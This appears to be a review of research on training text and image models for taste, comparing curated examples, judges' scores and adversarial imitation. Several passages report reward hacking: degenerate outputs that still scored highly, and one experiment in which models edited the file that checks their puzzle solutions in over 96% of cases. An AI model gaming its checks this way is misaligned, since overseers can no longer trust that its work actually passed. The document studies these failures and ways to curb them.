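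The savings may still leave too much work for a human expert. If reading a story and writing a critique takes 20 minutes, 150,000 gradings take 50,000 hours. A twentieth of that is 2,500 hours, which is more than a year of full-time work and would recover 80% of the gain for one small model. Ye and Benton also ran each method only once or twice, and they acknowledge that Claude's judgements are simpler than a real expert's. Several human experts would disagree with one another, so the judge would learn from a less consistent standard.

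### Experiments with human evaluators

*Rewarding Creativity* provides the strongest evidence from human evaluations that optimising a judge's score can improve stories. Its judge, a 32B model, was trained on more than 4,000 pairs of stories that professional screenwriters had compared, and on pairs where several leading language models agreed on the better story. It discusses qualities such as coherence and originality before choosing between two stories. On 500 other pairs, it agreed with the screenwriters 68.3% of the time, compared with 62.0% for a prompted Claude 4 Sonnet and 54.1% for a standard reward model.

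The 72B writing model was trained first on a large body of fiction and then on about 5,000 excerpts from published novels, each with an outline and character profiles that language models had inferred from the text. The last stage was reinforcement learning against the judge. Human annotators compared the results on 300 new prompts.

| The fully trained writer against | Won | Tied | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
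| The same writer before score optimisation | 72.4% | 10.1% | 17.5% |
| A writer trained with a standard reward model | 66.8% | 12.3% | 20.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.1% | 15.5% | 25.4% |

The first row is the most informative because it compares a single model before and after training against the judge. The second is less impressive than it looks, since the standard reward model agreed with the screenwriters only slightly more often than chance. Even so, in this experiment the model trained against the more accurate judge wrote better, and it still led with a win rate of 62.7% when the researchers used the same training method for both judges. Accuracy on fixed pairs may be a good guide to which judge will produce the better writer when one judge is barely better than guessing, but a poor guide when both are fairly accurate. The annotators judged short continuations of a supplied outline,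 so the result is little evidence of whether the model can devise a good plot.

People also did the final evaluation in a study of much shorter texts. Wei, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Igniting Creative Writing in Small Language Models*, trained a 7B model to write Chinese greetings, such as wishes for the New Year or for the owner of a new car. They compared a prompted judge with a trained reward model. The judge's instructions came from a contest between three language models. One wrote poor greetings that looked good, another tried to detect them, and the third analysed the detector's mistakes and suggested corrections. During the 7B model's training, the prompted judge scored each greeting 1 or 0. The reward model learned from 7,896 pairs of greetings that another group of language models had debated and ranked.

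Trained evaluators scored the greetings for language, creativity, emotional effect, cultural fit and content. A greeting counted as excellent if its weighted score was at least 2 out of 3.

| Training | Common occasions | Less common occasions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.6% | 53.8% |
| Fine-tuning on examples | 90.0% | 86.2% |
| Fine-tuning, then reward model | 94.6% | 91.2% |
| Prompted judge only | 95.0% | 92.4% |
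| Fine-tuning, then prompted judge | 93.0% | 90.2% |

The prompted judge and the reward model did almost equally well. Every percentage is a multiple of 0.2, which suggests 500 greetings per figure, so the difference between 95.0% and 94.6% would be two greetings. Both methods added about five points to the result from fine-tuning. But the prompted judge needed less preparation and worked without fine-tuning first, whereas training with the reward model alone did not converge. Wei and colleagues doubt whether the findings extend to longer forms. Greetings follow conventions that most readers know, and scoring 2 out of 3 is easier than writing a story worth publishing.

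*Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) also trained models to write in Chinese, but people played a smaller part in its evaluation. Its pairwise judge generates principles suited to the request, critiques two responses against them, and scores both. The paper compares this judge with a scalar reward model, which scores each response separately. The scalar model was trained on about 200,000 preferences and the pairwise judge on about 10,000 pairs. On fixed pairs of creative and cultural writing, the scalar model was right 64.7% of the time and the pairwise judge 57.5%.

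To turn comparisons into rewards, Jia and colleagues had the writer produce 16 responses to a request and picked one at random as a standard. Each response earned 1 point if the judge preferred it to the standard and lost 1 point if not. Like the bounded scores that Kwa and colleagues recommended, this limits how much the writer can gain from one extreme error by the judge. The standard also improves as the writer does.

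Training with the less accurate judge, the pairwise one, again produced the higher-rated model. On the researchers' own set of 211 requests, the pairwise method raised a 32B model's score from 1.23 to 3.84, while the scalar method raised the same model's score to 2.83. The scalar method led to longer responses, and 22% of their text explained how well they met the request, compared with 4% for the pairwise method. But the researchers used a different training algorithm with each judge, so the judge may not explain the whole difference. The scores came from another reward model, trained on human ratings of responses to the same 211 requests.

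The people in this study compared a different set of models, which had undergone supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. Over 166 requests, they preferred the model trained with the pairwise judge to its fine-tuned starting point 47 times, preferred the starting point 13 times, and saw no difference in the other 106. Against a version trained with the scalar reward model, the pairwise version won 28 times and lost 18, with 120 ties. A fair coin tossed 46 times would give a split at least that uneven nearly one time in five. The human comparisons support optimising a judge's score over fine-tuning alone, but they do not show that one judge was better than the other.

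### Why approval from a model is weak evidence

In Jia and colleagues' experiment, the writer trained with the scalar method began producing largely unreadable gibberish early in training. It still scored highest of all the models they compared on WritingBench, a public set of writing tasks that a language model grades out of 10. It scored 8.87, against 8.55 for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and 8.29 for the pairwise method. On the researchers' own requests, however, it beat only the model it had started from.

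This makes the results in *UniCreative* hard to interpret. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a judge on LitBench and the Chinese greetings to write new criteria for each request before choosing between two responses. An 8B writer trained with this judge improved from 77.1 to 82.4 out of 100 on WritingBench, and from 73.7 to 80.8 on the part that covers literature and art. The share of its greetings rated excellent rose from 68.0% to 93.6%. Language models scored all these tests. The prompted judge from the earlier greetings study scored the greetings, and the new judge was trained on the same collection, so the two probably share some preferences.

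Some of the improvement may also have nothing to do with taste. In *UniCreative*, the writing model gained 2 points for winning a comparison, but lost 5 for writing a long piece without an outline or a short one with an outline. It could lose up to 5 more if the text was the wrong length. The paper describes the model's ability to decide when to plan as emergent, although the reward directly penalised the wrong choice. A grader that rewards organisation and the requested length would give higher scores even if the sentences were no better.

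Shared preferences can inflate the measured gain even when the training judge and the evaluator are separate models. Suppose the training judge's score is the sum of three independent, normally distributed parts, each with a standard deviation of 1: the story's true quality, an error shared with the evaluator, and an error of the judge's own. The score then has a standard deviation of √3, and picking the best of 16 stories raises it by about 3.1, with each part contributing about 1.0. The evaluator's score includes both true quality and the shared error, so it rises by about 2.0, twice the real gain. If the training judge were also the evaluator, the measured gain would be 3.1.

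Ye and Benton's 39-point gain is of this last kind, because Claude Opus 4.1 both trained the writer and measured its progress. That is reasonable for their purpose, which was to find out how few resources a weak judge needs to learn an expert's standard, whatever that standard is, but it doesn't show how much of the gain a human reader would notice. In Raychev and colleagues' experiment, the small judges had learned from the reference judge's own labels, so any errors they picked up from it could also have raised the reference judge's scores.

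Both experiments also produced a fault that may not show up at all in scores for individual stories. Ye and Benton's writer moved towards mode collapse when it was trained on the expert's own scores without a drift penalty. In Raychev and colleagues' run with a 4B writer and a 4B answer-only judge, 94% of the stories at the peak rating began with the same line. A person who read ten of these stories in a row would notice the repetition, but an evaluator that reads only one or two at a time can't detect it and has no grounds to mark down a good opening line.

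## Experiments that compare or combine examples and scores

A developer can discourage repetitive stories by building a reward for variety into the training loss. Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025) did this in *Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing*, using stories from the Reddit forum r/WritingPrompts, where many people write to the same prompt and readers vote on the results. The votes determined which story in each pair counted as preferred. People wrote all the stories, so the preferred ones could also serve as examples to imitate.

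One of the losses in this experiment, odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO), puts imitation and preference learning into a single formula:

$$L = -\log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \lambda \log \sigma\left(\log \frac{\text{odds}(y_w \mid x)}{\text{odds}(y_l \mid x)}\right), \qquad \text{odds}(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{1-\pi(y \mid x)}$$

The first term is the ordinary likelihood loss on the preferred story $y_w$. The second grows when the model assigns the rejected story $y_l$ at least as high a probability as the preferred one, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. The researchers also used DPO, after a first round of supervised fine-tuning.

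To protect variety, they multiplied the loss on each pair by the preferred story's deviation, which is its average distance from the other stories for the same prompt. Suppose three people write about a dog on the moon. Two write adventures that are 0.2 apart on some measure of difference, and the third writes a story about loneliness that is 0.8 from both. Each adventure has a deviation of 0.5 and the story about loneliness has 0.8, so a pair in which the story about loneliness is preferred counts 1.6 times as much as one in which an adventure is preferred. The method needs at least three stories per prompt, because two stories always have equal deviations.

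With this change to DPO, an 8-billion-parameter model wrote stories about as varied as the human ones and, by an automatic score, similar in quality to those of GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. Human evaluators compared the model with ordinary DPO and with GPT-4o, and their judgements supported the claim that it gained variety while keeping its quality. They did not compare it with a model that had only imitated the same stories, so the experiment is good evidence that preference learning can be less repetitive but does not show that it beats imitation. Chung and colleagues also tried PPO in pilot runs, without success, and point to the difficulty of building a robust reward model for creative writing.

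*Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) uses a determinant to reward the variety of a whole group of responses. For two responses whose meanings have a cosine similarity of $c$, the determinant is $1-c^2$, which is 0.19 when $c$ is 0.9 and 0.91 when $c$ is 0.3. It falls to zero if any two responses are identical in meaning, so a model can't score well by repeating its best idea.

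Other researchers have looked for the stage of training at which variety disappears. *Narrative Flattening* (2026) cites an earlier finding that reinforcement learning from human feedback leaves a model's outputs less varied than supervised fine-tuning does. The paper follows the fiction of one family of models from the pretrained version through supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Overall, according to its subtitle, this training "compresses thematic, affective, and stylistic variation". However, DPO starts from a model that supervised fine-tuning has already changed, so the paper doesn't compare the two methods from the same starting point.

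In *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026), the researchers first continue pretraining the model on creative writing they selected for varied styles and narratives, then apply reinforcement learning. The examples come first because reinforcement learning can only build on what the model can already write.

### Rankings, comments, sketches and revisions

Few experiments have given different kinds of expert feedback an equal amount of expert time. Wu, Swearngin and colleagues (2025), in *Improving User Interface Generation Models from Designer Feedback*, did so at Apple, with a model that writes the code for a web page from a short description. A page has to be usable as well as attractive, so taste is only part of the task. The researchers recruited 21 professional designers from their own company, and each spent ten and a half minutes on each of four kinds of feedback:

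- ranking, in which the designer picked the better of two pages;
- commenting, in which the designer typed a list of criticisms of one page;
- sketching, in which the designer marked places on the page and attached a short comment to each;
- revising, in which the designer edited the page in ordinary design software.

Wu and colleagues turned all of this feedback into pairs. A revised page counted as preferred to its original. For comments and sketches, a language model rewrote the page's code as the designer had asked, and the rewritten page counted as preferred. The researchers then trained a separate reward model on each kind of pair and used it to score new pages generated by a 32B code model. Finally, they used ORPO to train the code model to prefer its highest-scoring pages to randomly chosen ones.

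Before training the reward models, the researchers checked the pairs. Six members of their team, all specialists in human-computer interaction, picked the better page in each pair without knowing which one the designer had preferred or how the pair had come about.

| Feedback | Pages or pairs the designers handled | Team members' agreement | Effect on the code model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rankings | 1,063 | 49.2% | Slightly worse |
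| Comments | 152 | 57.3% | Little or no gain |
| Sketches | 181 | 63.6% | Largest gain |
| Revisions | 64 | 76.1% | Gain |

Designers agreed on the rankings no more often than chance would predict. The pairs were hard to rank because an automatic judge had discarded the worst 24 of every 32 pages, and designers often had to choose between two pages with different faults. Having designers revise a page avoids this difficulty. If the total price is hard to find on a checkout page, one designer may put it in a bright colour and another may move it to an empty corner. The two designers might rank pages differently, but both revisions can be better than the original.

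The last column comes from 405 blind comparisons, in which six members of the research team chose between pages made by two of six models. That is only 27 comparisons per pair of models, so small differences are unreliable. The team also supplied both the agreement figures and the final verdicts, so feedback that happened to match the team's taste would have done well on both.

Wu and colleagues then used the reward model from the sketches to train two other code models, and both improved. The better one beat GPT-5 in the same kind of blind comparison. Its newer base model had outperformed the best model from the first experiment before any of this training, so the designers' 181 annotated pages may explain only part of its performance.

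None of the code models learned by imitating the revised pages. Designers seldom write code, so they could not easily produce examples in the form the model must output. Their revisions instead trained a judge to recognise improvements. A novelist's revision is already text, so a developer could use it either as an example for the model to imitate or to train a judge.

### Turning examples into a judge

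A developer can also make pairs from existing exemplars by matching each one with the model's own attempt at the same prompt and always counting the exemplar as the winner. This gives the model the examples of bad work that ordinary fine-tuning lacks, without requiring new expert judgements. DITTO, one such method, learns from fewer than ten demonstrations.

The weakness of this rule is that it always prefers the exemplar, even when the model's attempt is just as good, and doesn't show which differences matter. Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, tried three rounds of DPO on such pairs for poetry, with erratic results. Their smallest model scored 48.6 out of 100 after the first round, 10.3 after the second and 29.3 after the third.

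Adversarial imitation replaces the fixed rule with a judge that has to work out the differences for itself:

1. The model writes its own responses to prompts for which the developer has exemplars.
2. A discriminator receives exemplars and the model's responses, and estimates which are the expert's.
3. The developer updates the discriminator to make its next guesses more accurate.
4. The model earns a reward for each response that the discriminator takes for the expert's, and reinforcement learning makes such responses more likely.
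5. The model writes new responses, and the process repeats.

The idea comes from inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward that would explain an expert's behaviour. Cai and colleagues derive their method from the formula behind DPO, which gives the best model for a reward $r$. They ask which reward would give the exemplars the highest likelihood under that best model. If $\phi$ stands for the reward's parameters and $L$ for the average log-likelihood, then

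$$\nabla_\phi L = \frac{1}{\beta}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\big[\nabla_\phi r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{model}}\big[\nabla_\phi r_\phi(x,y)\big]\Big)$$

The first term raises the reward for the expert's work, and the second lowers the reward for the model's work. When the reward can no longer distinguish the two, the terms cancel and learning stops.

Supervised fine-tuning maximises the same likelihood more directly, but Cai and colleagues give two reasons for using their less direct method. First, their models reason before they answer, and a published poem comes without the poet's reasoning, so fine-tuning on it gives the model no practice in planning. Second, their method trains the model on its own writing, including its mistakes.

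In this method the judge comes from the exemplars, and it changes as the model does. That makes it different from a fixed reward model. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, use the standard formula for the best possible discriminator. If $\rho(z)$ is the share of human stories with some feature $z$ and $\pi(z)$ is the share of the model's stories with it, then

$$D(z) = \frac{\rho(z)}{\rho(z)+\pi(z)}$$

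Suppose 10% of human stories and 50% of the model's have an ominous tone, and the discriminator uses only tone to tell them apart. An ominous story then gets a reward of 0.1/0.6, or about 0.17. The reward rises as the model writes fewer ominous stories, and reaches 0.5 when the shares are equal. A fixed judge that favours ominous stories gives the thousandth one as high a score as the first. The discriminator gives a feature a reward below 0.5 only when the model uses it more often than humans do, so it pushes directly against loss of variety.

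The same formula implies the usual ceiling on imitation, since every story earns 0.5 once the model's stories match the exemplars in every feature. A discriminator also measures quality only as resemblance to the exemplars. If they all came from one magazine that favoured stories ending in the rain, the model would be rewarded for writing such endings.

### Poems that pass for a poet's

Cai and colleagues tested their method on about 40,000 English poems from the Poetry Foundation's website. GPT-5 wrote a short prompt for each poem, and the original poem served as the exemplar. One language model both wrote poems and acted as the discriminator.

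The discriminator compared the poet's poem with the writer model's and could declare a tie. It earned 1 point for picking out the poet's poem, half a point for a tie, and nothing for a mistake. The writer model earned 1 point when the discriminator mistook its poem for the poet's, and 0.6 for a tie. The tie option matters most late in training. Without it, a discriminator that can't tell the poems apart has to guess, and the writer model's reward becomes noise.

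On 256 other prompts, GPT-5 scored each poem for literary quality and for how well it followed the prompt, and also chose between the model's poem and the published one.

| Training | Wins against the poet, 1.5B model | 3B model | 7B model | Score out of 100, 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.2% | 54.0 |
| Fine-tuning on the poems | 2.3% | 2.3% | 5.9% | 65.4 |
| DPO with the poet as winner (best round) | 0.0% | 6.6% | 5.1% | 66.5 |
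| Adversarial imitation | 7.8% | 17.2% | 25.0% | 77.3 |

All the methods used the same poems and the same starting models. The 7B adversarial run used four times as many processors as fine-tuning. The adversarial writer also learned to plan before it wrote, for example by listing sensory details a child might remember about a father leaving. Planning alone does not seem to explain the gain. Another baseline fine-tuned the model on the poems together with reasoning that the base model had made up for them, and it won only 5.1% of comparisons at 7B.

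A 25% win rate is harder to interpret. No person read the poems for the evaluation, and in earlier tests prompted judges overrated text by language models. GPT-5 had also written the prompts from the published poems, and it considered how well each poem followed its prompt. A model's poem that follows a one-line prompt closely could therefore beat a better poem that follows it less closely. The ranking of the training methods is more credible than the win rates, since the same judge assessed all the methods. Even so, a method that teaches the model to plan around the prompt may do particularly well with this judge.

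Another result casts doubt on the discriminator as a judge of poetry. After training, Cai and colleagues had each model produce several answers and used the discriminator to pick a winner by knockout. This raised the 7B model's accuracy on mathematics problems from 57.5% to 68.4%. On poems, the 7B model's win rate stayed at 25.0% and its score rose by about two points. The 3B model's win rate on poems rose from 17.2% to 21.9%, a difference of about 12 poems. A discriminator learns to tell the poet's work from the model's, which may not help it much to choose between two of the model's poems.

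### Combining the discriminator with a score

Cai and colleagues did without any outside score. Damani and colleagues multiplied the two kinds of reward:

$$R(x,y) = \text{passes}(x,y) \times D(x,y)$$

A response has to do well on two factors. The first is 1 if the response meets an outside standard and 0 if it does not. The second is the discriminator's estimate of how likely it is that a human wrote it.

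Their first test was fixing bugs in programs. Training on the unit tests alone made the model accurate, but it tended to rewrite whole programs despite instructions not to. Fine-tuning on human fixes taught it to make small edits that often didn't work. With the combined reward, accuracy rose from 50% to 65%, and the edits stayed about as small as human ones. Training on the discriminator's reward alone also produced small edits but did not improve accuracy. Every example shows how large an edit is, but not why it works. For the same reason, a model that imitates prose may learn surface habits more readily than structure.

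Stories have no unit tests, so the researchers used a prompted judge instead. A story passed if Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite preferred it to a popular Reddit story for the same prompt, so the experiment directly tests combining exemplars with a judge's score. All the versions started from the same 8B model, which had already been fine-tuned on 25,000 Reddit stories. GPT-5.5, with different instructions, did the final evaluation on 200 prompts.

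Fine-tuning alone made the stories worse. They won fewer comparisons than the original model's and often fell into loops. In one sample, the hero takes a deep breath five times and his heart swells with joy three times. Theory predicts that errors will accumulate like this when a model is never trained on its own writing. However, the examples were popular forum posts, and the researchers trained on them for a single pass, so training on carefully chosen books might not have the same effect.

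Training on the judge's score alone produced the highest win rate and the narrowest range. GPT-5.5 labelled the tone of more than half of the stories as ominous, compared with 10% of the human ones. It marked about 30% as overwritten, compared with almost none of the human ones. One sample describes air "as soft and airy as a principal cloud". The training judge's instructions listed imagery and tension as qualities to look for, which may explain the ornate imagery and the ominous tone. The evaluator rated these stories slightly above those from the combined reward, even though its instructions warned against ornate prose.

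The combined reward raised the win rate against human stories from 2% to 22%, slightly below the score-only version. Its stories were more varied and much closer to the human ones in genre, tone, pacing and the other features that GPT-5.5 labelled. With the strongest drift penalty the researchers tried, the score-only model gained less and its stories still differed more from the human ones. The researchers suggest this is because the penalty works on individual tokens, so a story can stay close to the starting model word by word and still have the same ominous plot as all the others.

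In the third test, the model had to solve an arithmetic puzzle and return its solution along with the file that checks it, so it could cheat by editing the checker. Models trained on the check alone cheated in more than 96% of cases, whatever the drift penalty. With the combined reward, the rate was 1%, and the share of puzzles the model solved rose from 20% to 60%. Cheating did begin to spread early in training with the combined reward, but the researchers think that once it became common, the discriminator began to identify it as a sign of the model's output, and cheating no longer increased the reward.

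Models can also exploit a judge of taste, and this result suggests a way to prevent some of that. If a trick raises the judge's score but seldom appears in the exemplars, the discriminator can use it to identify the model's output. But the discriminator may not detect a story that raises its score with a slightly too neat ending, because such a story is much closer to what people write than a doctored test file is.

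### Surface features and unstable training

A discriminator relies on whichever difference between human and model stories it learns first. When Damani and colleagues gave it the full text of the stories, it relied heavily on length, and the length of the model's stories swung widely during training. A cycle could explain these swings. If human stories are longer, long stories get a higher reward, so the model writes longer ones until they are longer than the human stories. The discriminator then associates length with the model, and short stories get a higher reward.

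The researchers stabilised training by showing the discriminator only summaries of the stories. Gemini wrote each summary under five headings, including plot, character and style, with at most three sentences for each. The discriminator could learn that human stories are less often ominous, but it never read the prose itself, which is a drawback in a task of taste. It also depended on Gemini's opinion, because the summaries commented on originality and emotional effect. The model's stories came to resemble human stories in outline, but the experiment did not show whether their prose did too.

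Both teams also trained the discriminator on a store of earlier responses, because a discriminator trained only on recent work forgets old tricks, and the model can return to them. Cai and colleagues found that without this store the model cycled through a set of tricks until the discriminator called everything a tie. Damani and colleagues also gave the discriminator a head start of 20 steps, and paused its training whenever it was right about more than 80% of the latest responses, so that it would not become too strong for the model to learn from.

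These measures did not fully work for poetry. The rewards of both the writer and the discriminator still oscillated, and so did the score on validation prompts, although it rose overall. Cai and colleagues suggest that some of the oscillation may come from the task itself, since several styles may be equally good and the model may be moving between them. Quality therefore depends on when training stops, and developers need a judge that is not involved in the training to choose that point.

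### What an hour of an expert's time yields

Apple's figures allow a rough comparison of what experts produce in an hour. The 21 designers spent about 3.7 hours in total on each kind of feedback. The last column below shows the number of pairs on which the research team would agree with the designer minus the number on which it would disagree, so that random choices would cancel out.

| Feedback | Items per hour | Agreements minus disagreements per hour |
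|---|---|---|
| Rankings | 289 | −5 |
| Comments | 41 | 6 |
| Sketches | 49 | 13 |
| Revisions | 17 | 9 |

This puts the four kinds of feedback in the same order as the models that learned from them, but the figure for rankings is uncertain. If the team's 695 ratings were split evenly among the four kinds, each agreement rate has a margin of error of about seven points. If the true rate for rankings were 55%, they would yield 29 net agreements an hour, more than any other kind. The poor result of the model trained on rankings suggests that the true rate was lower, at least for these difficult pairs. Where the differences in quality are larger, quick rankings may well be the best use of an hour.

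Rankings also improve when many people contribute. In 2024, Zhang and others released a large public collection of rated captions from The New Yorker's weekly cartoon caption contest for research. According to *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025), each caption has between a few dozen and a few thousand ratings as unfunny, somewhat funny or funny, and GPT-4 Turbo picks the funnier of two captions about 70% of the time. *Bridging the Creativity Understanding Gap* (2025) claims that a small amount of human preference data can bring a language model to expert level at ranking captions. A one-line joke takes seconds to rate, but collecting a thousand expert ratings for each of many short stories would be too expensive.

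A critique takes less time to write than a revision, but a person or a model then has to act on it. In the Apple study, a language model had to act on vague requests, such as improving a page's "information hierarchy", and the resulting pairs were not much better than chance. The model did better with the sketches, which came with shorter comments tied to particular places. Critiques were more useful in the earlier experiment, in which a judge learned to write them, because nobody had to turn them into a new draft.

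A revision shows both what is wrong with a draft and one way to fix it, but a designer needed about as long for one revision as for 17 rankings. At the fees Chakrabarty and colleagues paid, a new example cost as much as ten judgements. Wu and colleagues think that work from outside a model's usual range matters especially in design, where excellent pages are often unusual. A revision only partly provides such work, because it usually keeps the draft's basic idea, even a dull one.

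In fiction, an expert can spend the hour choosing examples instead of writing them. An editor who reads 250 words a minute can read three published 5,000-word stories in that time and decide which of them a model should learn from. Each story she keeps can be used for fine-tuning, or compared repeatedly with the model's own stories in adversarial training. None of these experiments tested this use of an expert's time. Cai and colleagues took their poems from an existing collection, and Damani and colleagues used Reddit votes to choose the stories.

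## Image generation: small curated sets and learned aesthetic scores

Developers of image generators have paid people skilled at judging images to choose training examples, and have measured how much the model improved. They have also trained models to score well on learned measures of how attractive a picture is.

Most of these generators are diffusion models, which learn by repairing spoiled pictures. During training, a program mixes random noise $\epsilon$ into a captioned picture, and the network has to predict what the noise was. The loss is the squared error of that prediction:

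$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert \epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)\big\rVert^2$$

Here $x_t$ is the noisy picture, $t$ the amount of noise and $c$ the caption. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at each step, guided by the user's prompt. Fine-tuning on exemplars continues training with the same loss, using only chosen pictures.

Score optimisation treats each step of noise removal as a decision. The model makes several pictures from one prompt, a judge scores the finished pictures, and reinforcement learning makes the steps that produced the high-scoring ones more likely.

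A developer can also train an image model more directly, by calculating how a tiny change to each pixel would alter the judge's score and using the result to adjust the model's parameters. This works because a pixel can become very slightly brighter. It is harder with prose, because no word lies a hundredth of the way from "quiet" to "cold". *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) lists two such methods, ReFL and DRaFT, and mentions another team's hypothesis that they are especially prone to over-optimisation, because the model learns exactly which changes raise the judge's score.

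### Two thousand pictures

Meta's Emu, from 2023, is the classic demonstration of fine-tuning on chosen pictures. Dai, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *Emu*, first trained a diffusion model on 1.1 billion captioned images. They then selected the exemplars in four stages:

1. Automatic filters reduced billions of images to a few hundred million. They removed offensive content, images covered in text, images that did not match their captions, and images with low aesthetic scores.
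2. Further filters, which used signals such as the number of likes, left 200,000 images.
3. Annotators with general training discarded the poor and middling images, leaving 20,000.
4. Annotators who understood the principles of photography kept the best 2,000.

The last group worked from guidelines on composition, lighting, colour and background. They also judged whether an image told a compelling story and was among the best they had seen of its subject. The guidelines favoured vibrant colours and advised against monochrome, which would rule out much admired photography. An aesthetic score, users' likes and a rubric all influenced the choice of examples, so Emu is not a pure case of imitation.

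The researchers had people write a new caption for each image, and then fine-tuned the model for at most 15,000 steps with 64 images per step. At that limit it would have seen each image about 480 times. They stopped while the loss was still falling, because longer training made the model worse at depicting the full range of subjects.

Five annotators compared each pair of pictures for visual appeal, without seeing the prompt. SDXL 1.0 was a leading publicly available model at the time.

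| Emu against | Prompts | Preferred Emu | Preferred the other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its untuned version | PartiPrompts, a standard set | 82.9% | 15.4% |
| Its untuned version | Prompts based on real users' requests | 91.2% | 7.9% |
| SDXL 1.0 | PartiPrompts | 68.4% | 29.5% |
| SDXL 1.0 | Prompts based on real users' requests | 71.3% | 27.5% |

A smaller experiment varied the number of fine-tuning images. The untuned model beat SDXL in 24.8% of comparisons. After fine-tuning on 100 of the images it won 60.3%, after 1,000 it won 63.2%, and after all 2,000 it won 67.0%. The first 100 images supplied about 84% of the total gain. Dai and colleagues suggest that the original model could already make beautiful pictures, but not reliably, and that fine-tuning restricted it to the better part of what it could produce. They warn that fine-tuning on so few images may not help with objects the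 model never learned to draw.

Emu also became better at depicting what the prompt asked for, which the researchers credit to the handwritten captions. They did not fine-tune a model on 2,000 ordinary photographs with equally careful captions, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from the choice of images. They also did not train a version against a score for comparison, or measure whether Emu's pictures had begun to look alike.

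Later developers kept the curated set but added other training after it. *HunyuanImage 3.0 Uses Reinforcement Learning and Thinking Tokens to Better Understand Prompts* describes how Tencent's model learned from human-annotated examples, then from preferences through DPO, and finally from reward models that scored how pleasing its pictures were. Krea, which makes image tools for designers and artists, followed the same order for its Krea 2 models. In *Krea 2 Technical Report*, Lee, Millon and colleagues describe fine-tuning separate copies of the model on small, hand-picked sets for different visual domains, then merging them into one. They report that this reduced the excessive saturation and texture problems of earlier versions. They also found, as Dai and colleagues had, that quality matters far more than quantity once the set is large enough.

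### How a model scores a picture

Many models that score images build on CLIP, a network that turns images and captions into lists of numbers, with similar lists for an image and a caption that fits it. The aesthetic predictor from LAION, a non-profit that publishes image datasets, adds a small network that turns CLIP's numbers for an image into one aesthetic score. The predictor doesn't take the prompt as input, so its score can't reflect whether the user wanted a blur.

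PickScore and HPSv2 fine-tune CLIP itself to predict which pictures people prefer. ImageReward starts from BLIP, a similar network, and relates the picture's features to the prompt's before scoring. All three learn from people's choices, much as a model that judges stories would.

*HPSv3* (2025) reports that a newer judge had accuracies of 72.8%, 85.4% and 76.9% on pairs of images from three collections of human preferences. The last figure comes from its own test set, on which PickScore and HPSv2 did much worse. When HPSv3 ranked whole image generators instead of single pictures, its ranking correlated with people's at 0.94. This figure is higher partly because each generator's score is averaged over many pictures, so individual errors cancel out. Reinforcement learning uses the scores of single pictures, so the accuracy on pairs is more relevant to it.

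Several training methods have used these judges. According to Hong and colleagues, DDPO used LAION's predictor as one of its rewards. Flow-GRPO combined PickScore with a check that the requested objects were present and correctly arranged, and DanceGRPO combined a later version of HPSv2 with CLIP. The last two methods generate a group of pictures for each prompt and reinforce those that score above the group's average.

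### Bright colours and extra limbs

Hong and colleagues trained copies of Janus-Pro, a small image model, against different judges and tracked each copy with several other measures. Janus-Pro produces an image as a sequence of tokens, like a language model, so the results may not apply exactly to diffusion models.

The copy trained against HPSv2 scored higher and higher on HPSv2 and on LAION's predictor, while it got worse at including the right objects and matching the prompt. Its pictures became vivid and over-saturated, and soon after 1,200 steps its scores began to collapse. A copy trained against an object detector made plain scenes with the object in the middle, and its aesthetic scores fell. Combining the two judges made training steadier, but the pictures were still over-saturated.

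With every judge, the models produced deformed objects, duplicated limbs and, in one case, a human body fused with a bear's head. To find out why the judges' scores didn't prevent this, the researchers collected 202 pairs of pictures, each with one deformed picture and one without deformities.

| Judge | Scored the sound picture higher | Tied | Scored the deformed picture higher |
|---|---|---|---|
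| LAION's predictor | 84 | 0 | 118 |
| HPSv2 | 108 | 0 | 94 |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 |

HPSv2 did about as well as random guessing. LAION's predictor did worse, and random guessing would do that badly only about once in 100 tries. ArtifactReward is the researchers' own judge, a general vision-language model whose instructions they tuned on about 200 examples of sound and deformed pictures. Adding it to training that optimised the HPSv2 score raised realism on WISE, a separate benchmark, from 0.45 to 0.58, but the aesthetics score fell from 0.61 to 0.55.

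The model trained against HPSv2 produced garish colours, but on WISE it still scored higher for both realism and aesthetics than the untrained model, which scored 0.36 and 0.38 respectively. Optimising a score can therefore improve the average picture while adding new faults.

The evidence for lost variety is less exact. Hong and colleagues judged the colours and plain compositions by eye, and reported no measure of how similar the pictures had become. *PAST* (2026) describes uniform patterns and lost detail as a continuing problem when developers train diffusion models by reinforcement learning. In a talk summarised by AI Engineer (2026), Krea showed four varied pictures of a burning skull from its own model above four similar orange skulls from a competitor's model. The example is vivid, but Krea chose both the prompt and the pictures.

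A clearer case is Krea 2's "prompt expander", a language model that rewrites a user's short request as a detailed description for the image model. Lee and colleagues trained it partly on scores for the resulting images, and it settled into a single safe style. They added a reward for visual differences among the pictures made from one prompt. When they gradually reduced this reward, the variety quickly disappeared again, so they kept the reward throughout training.

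Some researchers have also tried adversarial imitation on images. *The Image as Its Own Reward* (2025) claims that an adversarial reward produces better-looking pictures than Flow-GRPO does with PickScore, and supports this with sample images. It also reports using reference pictures to shift a model to an anime style, a task in which the user wants the output to resemble the examples.

### Krea's explanation of the "AI look"

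At the end of July 2025, Krea released FLUX.1 Krea, which it had developed with Black Forest Labs, the maker of the FLUX models. Krea promoted the model as a way to avoid the "AI look": waxy skin, soft textures, bright images and heavily blurred backgrounds. Krea was describing its own product when it explained this look.

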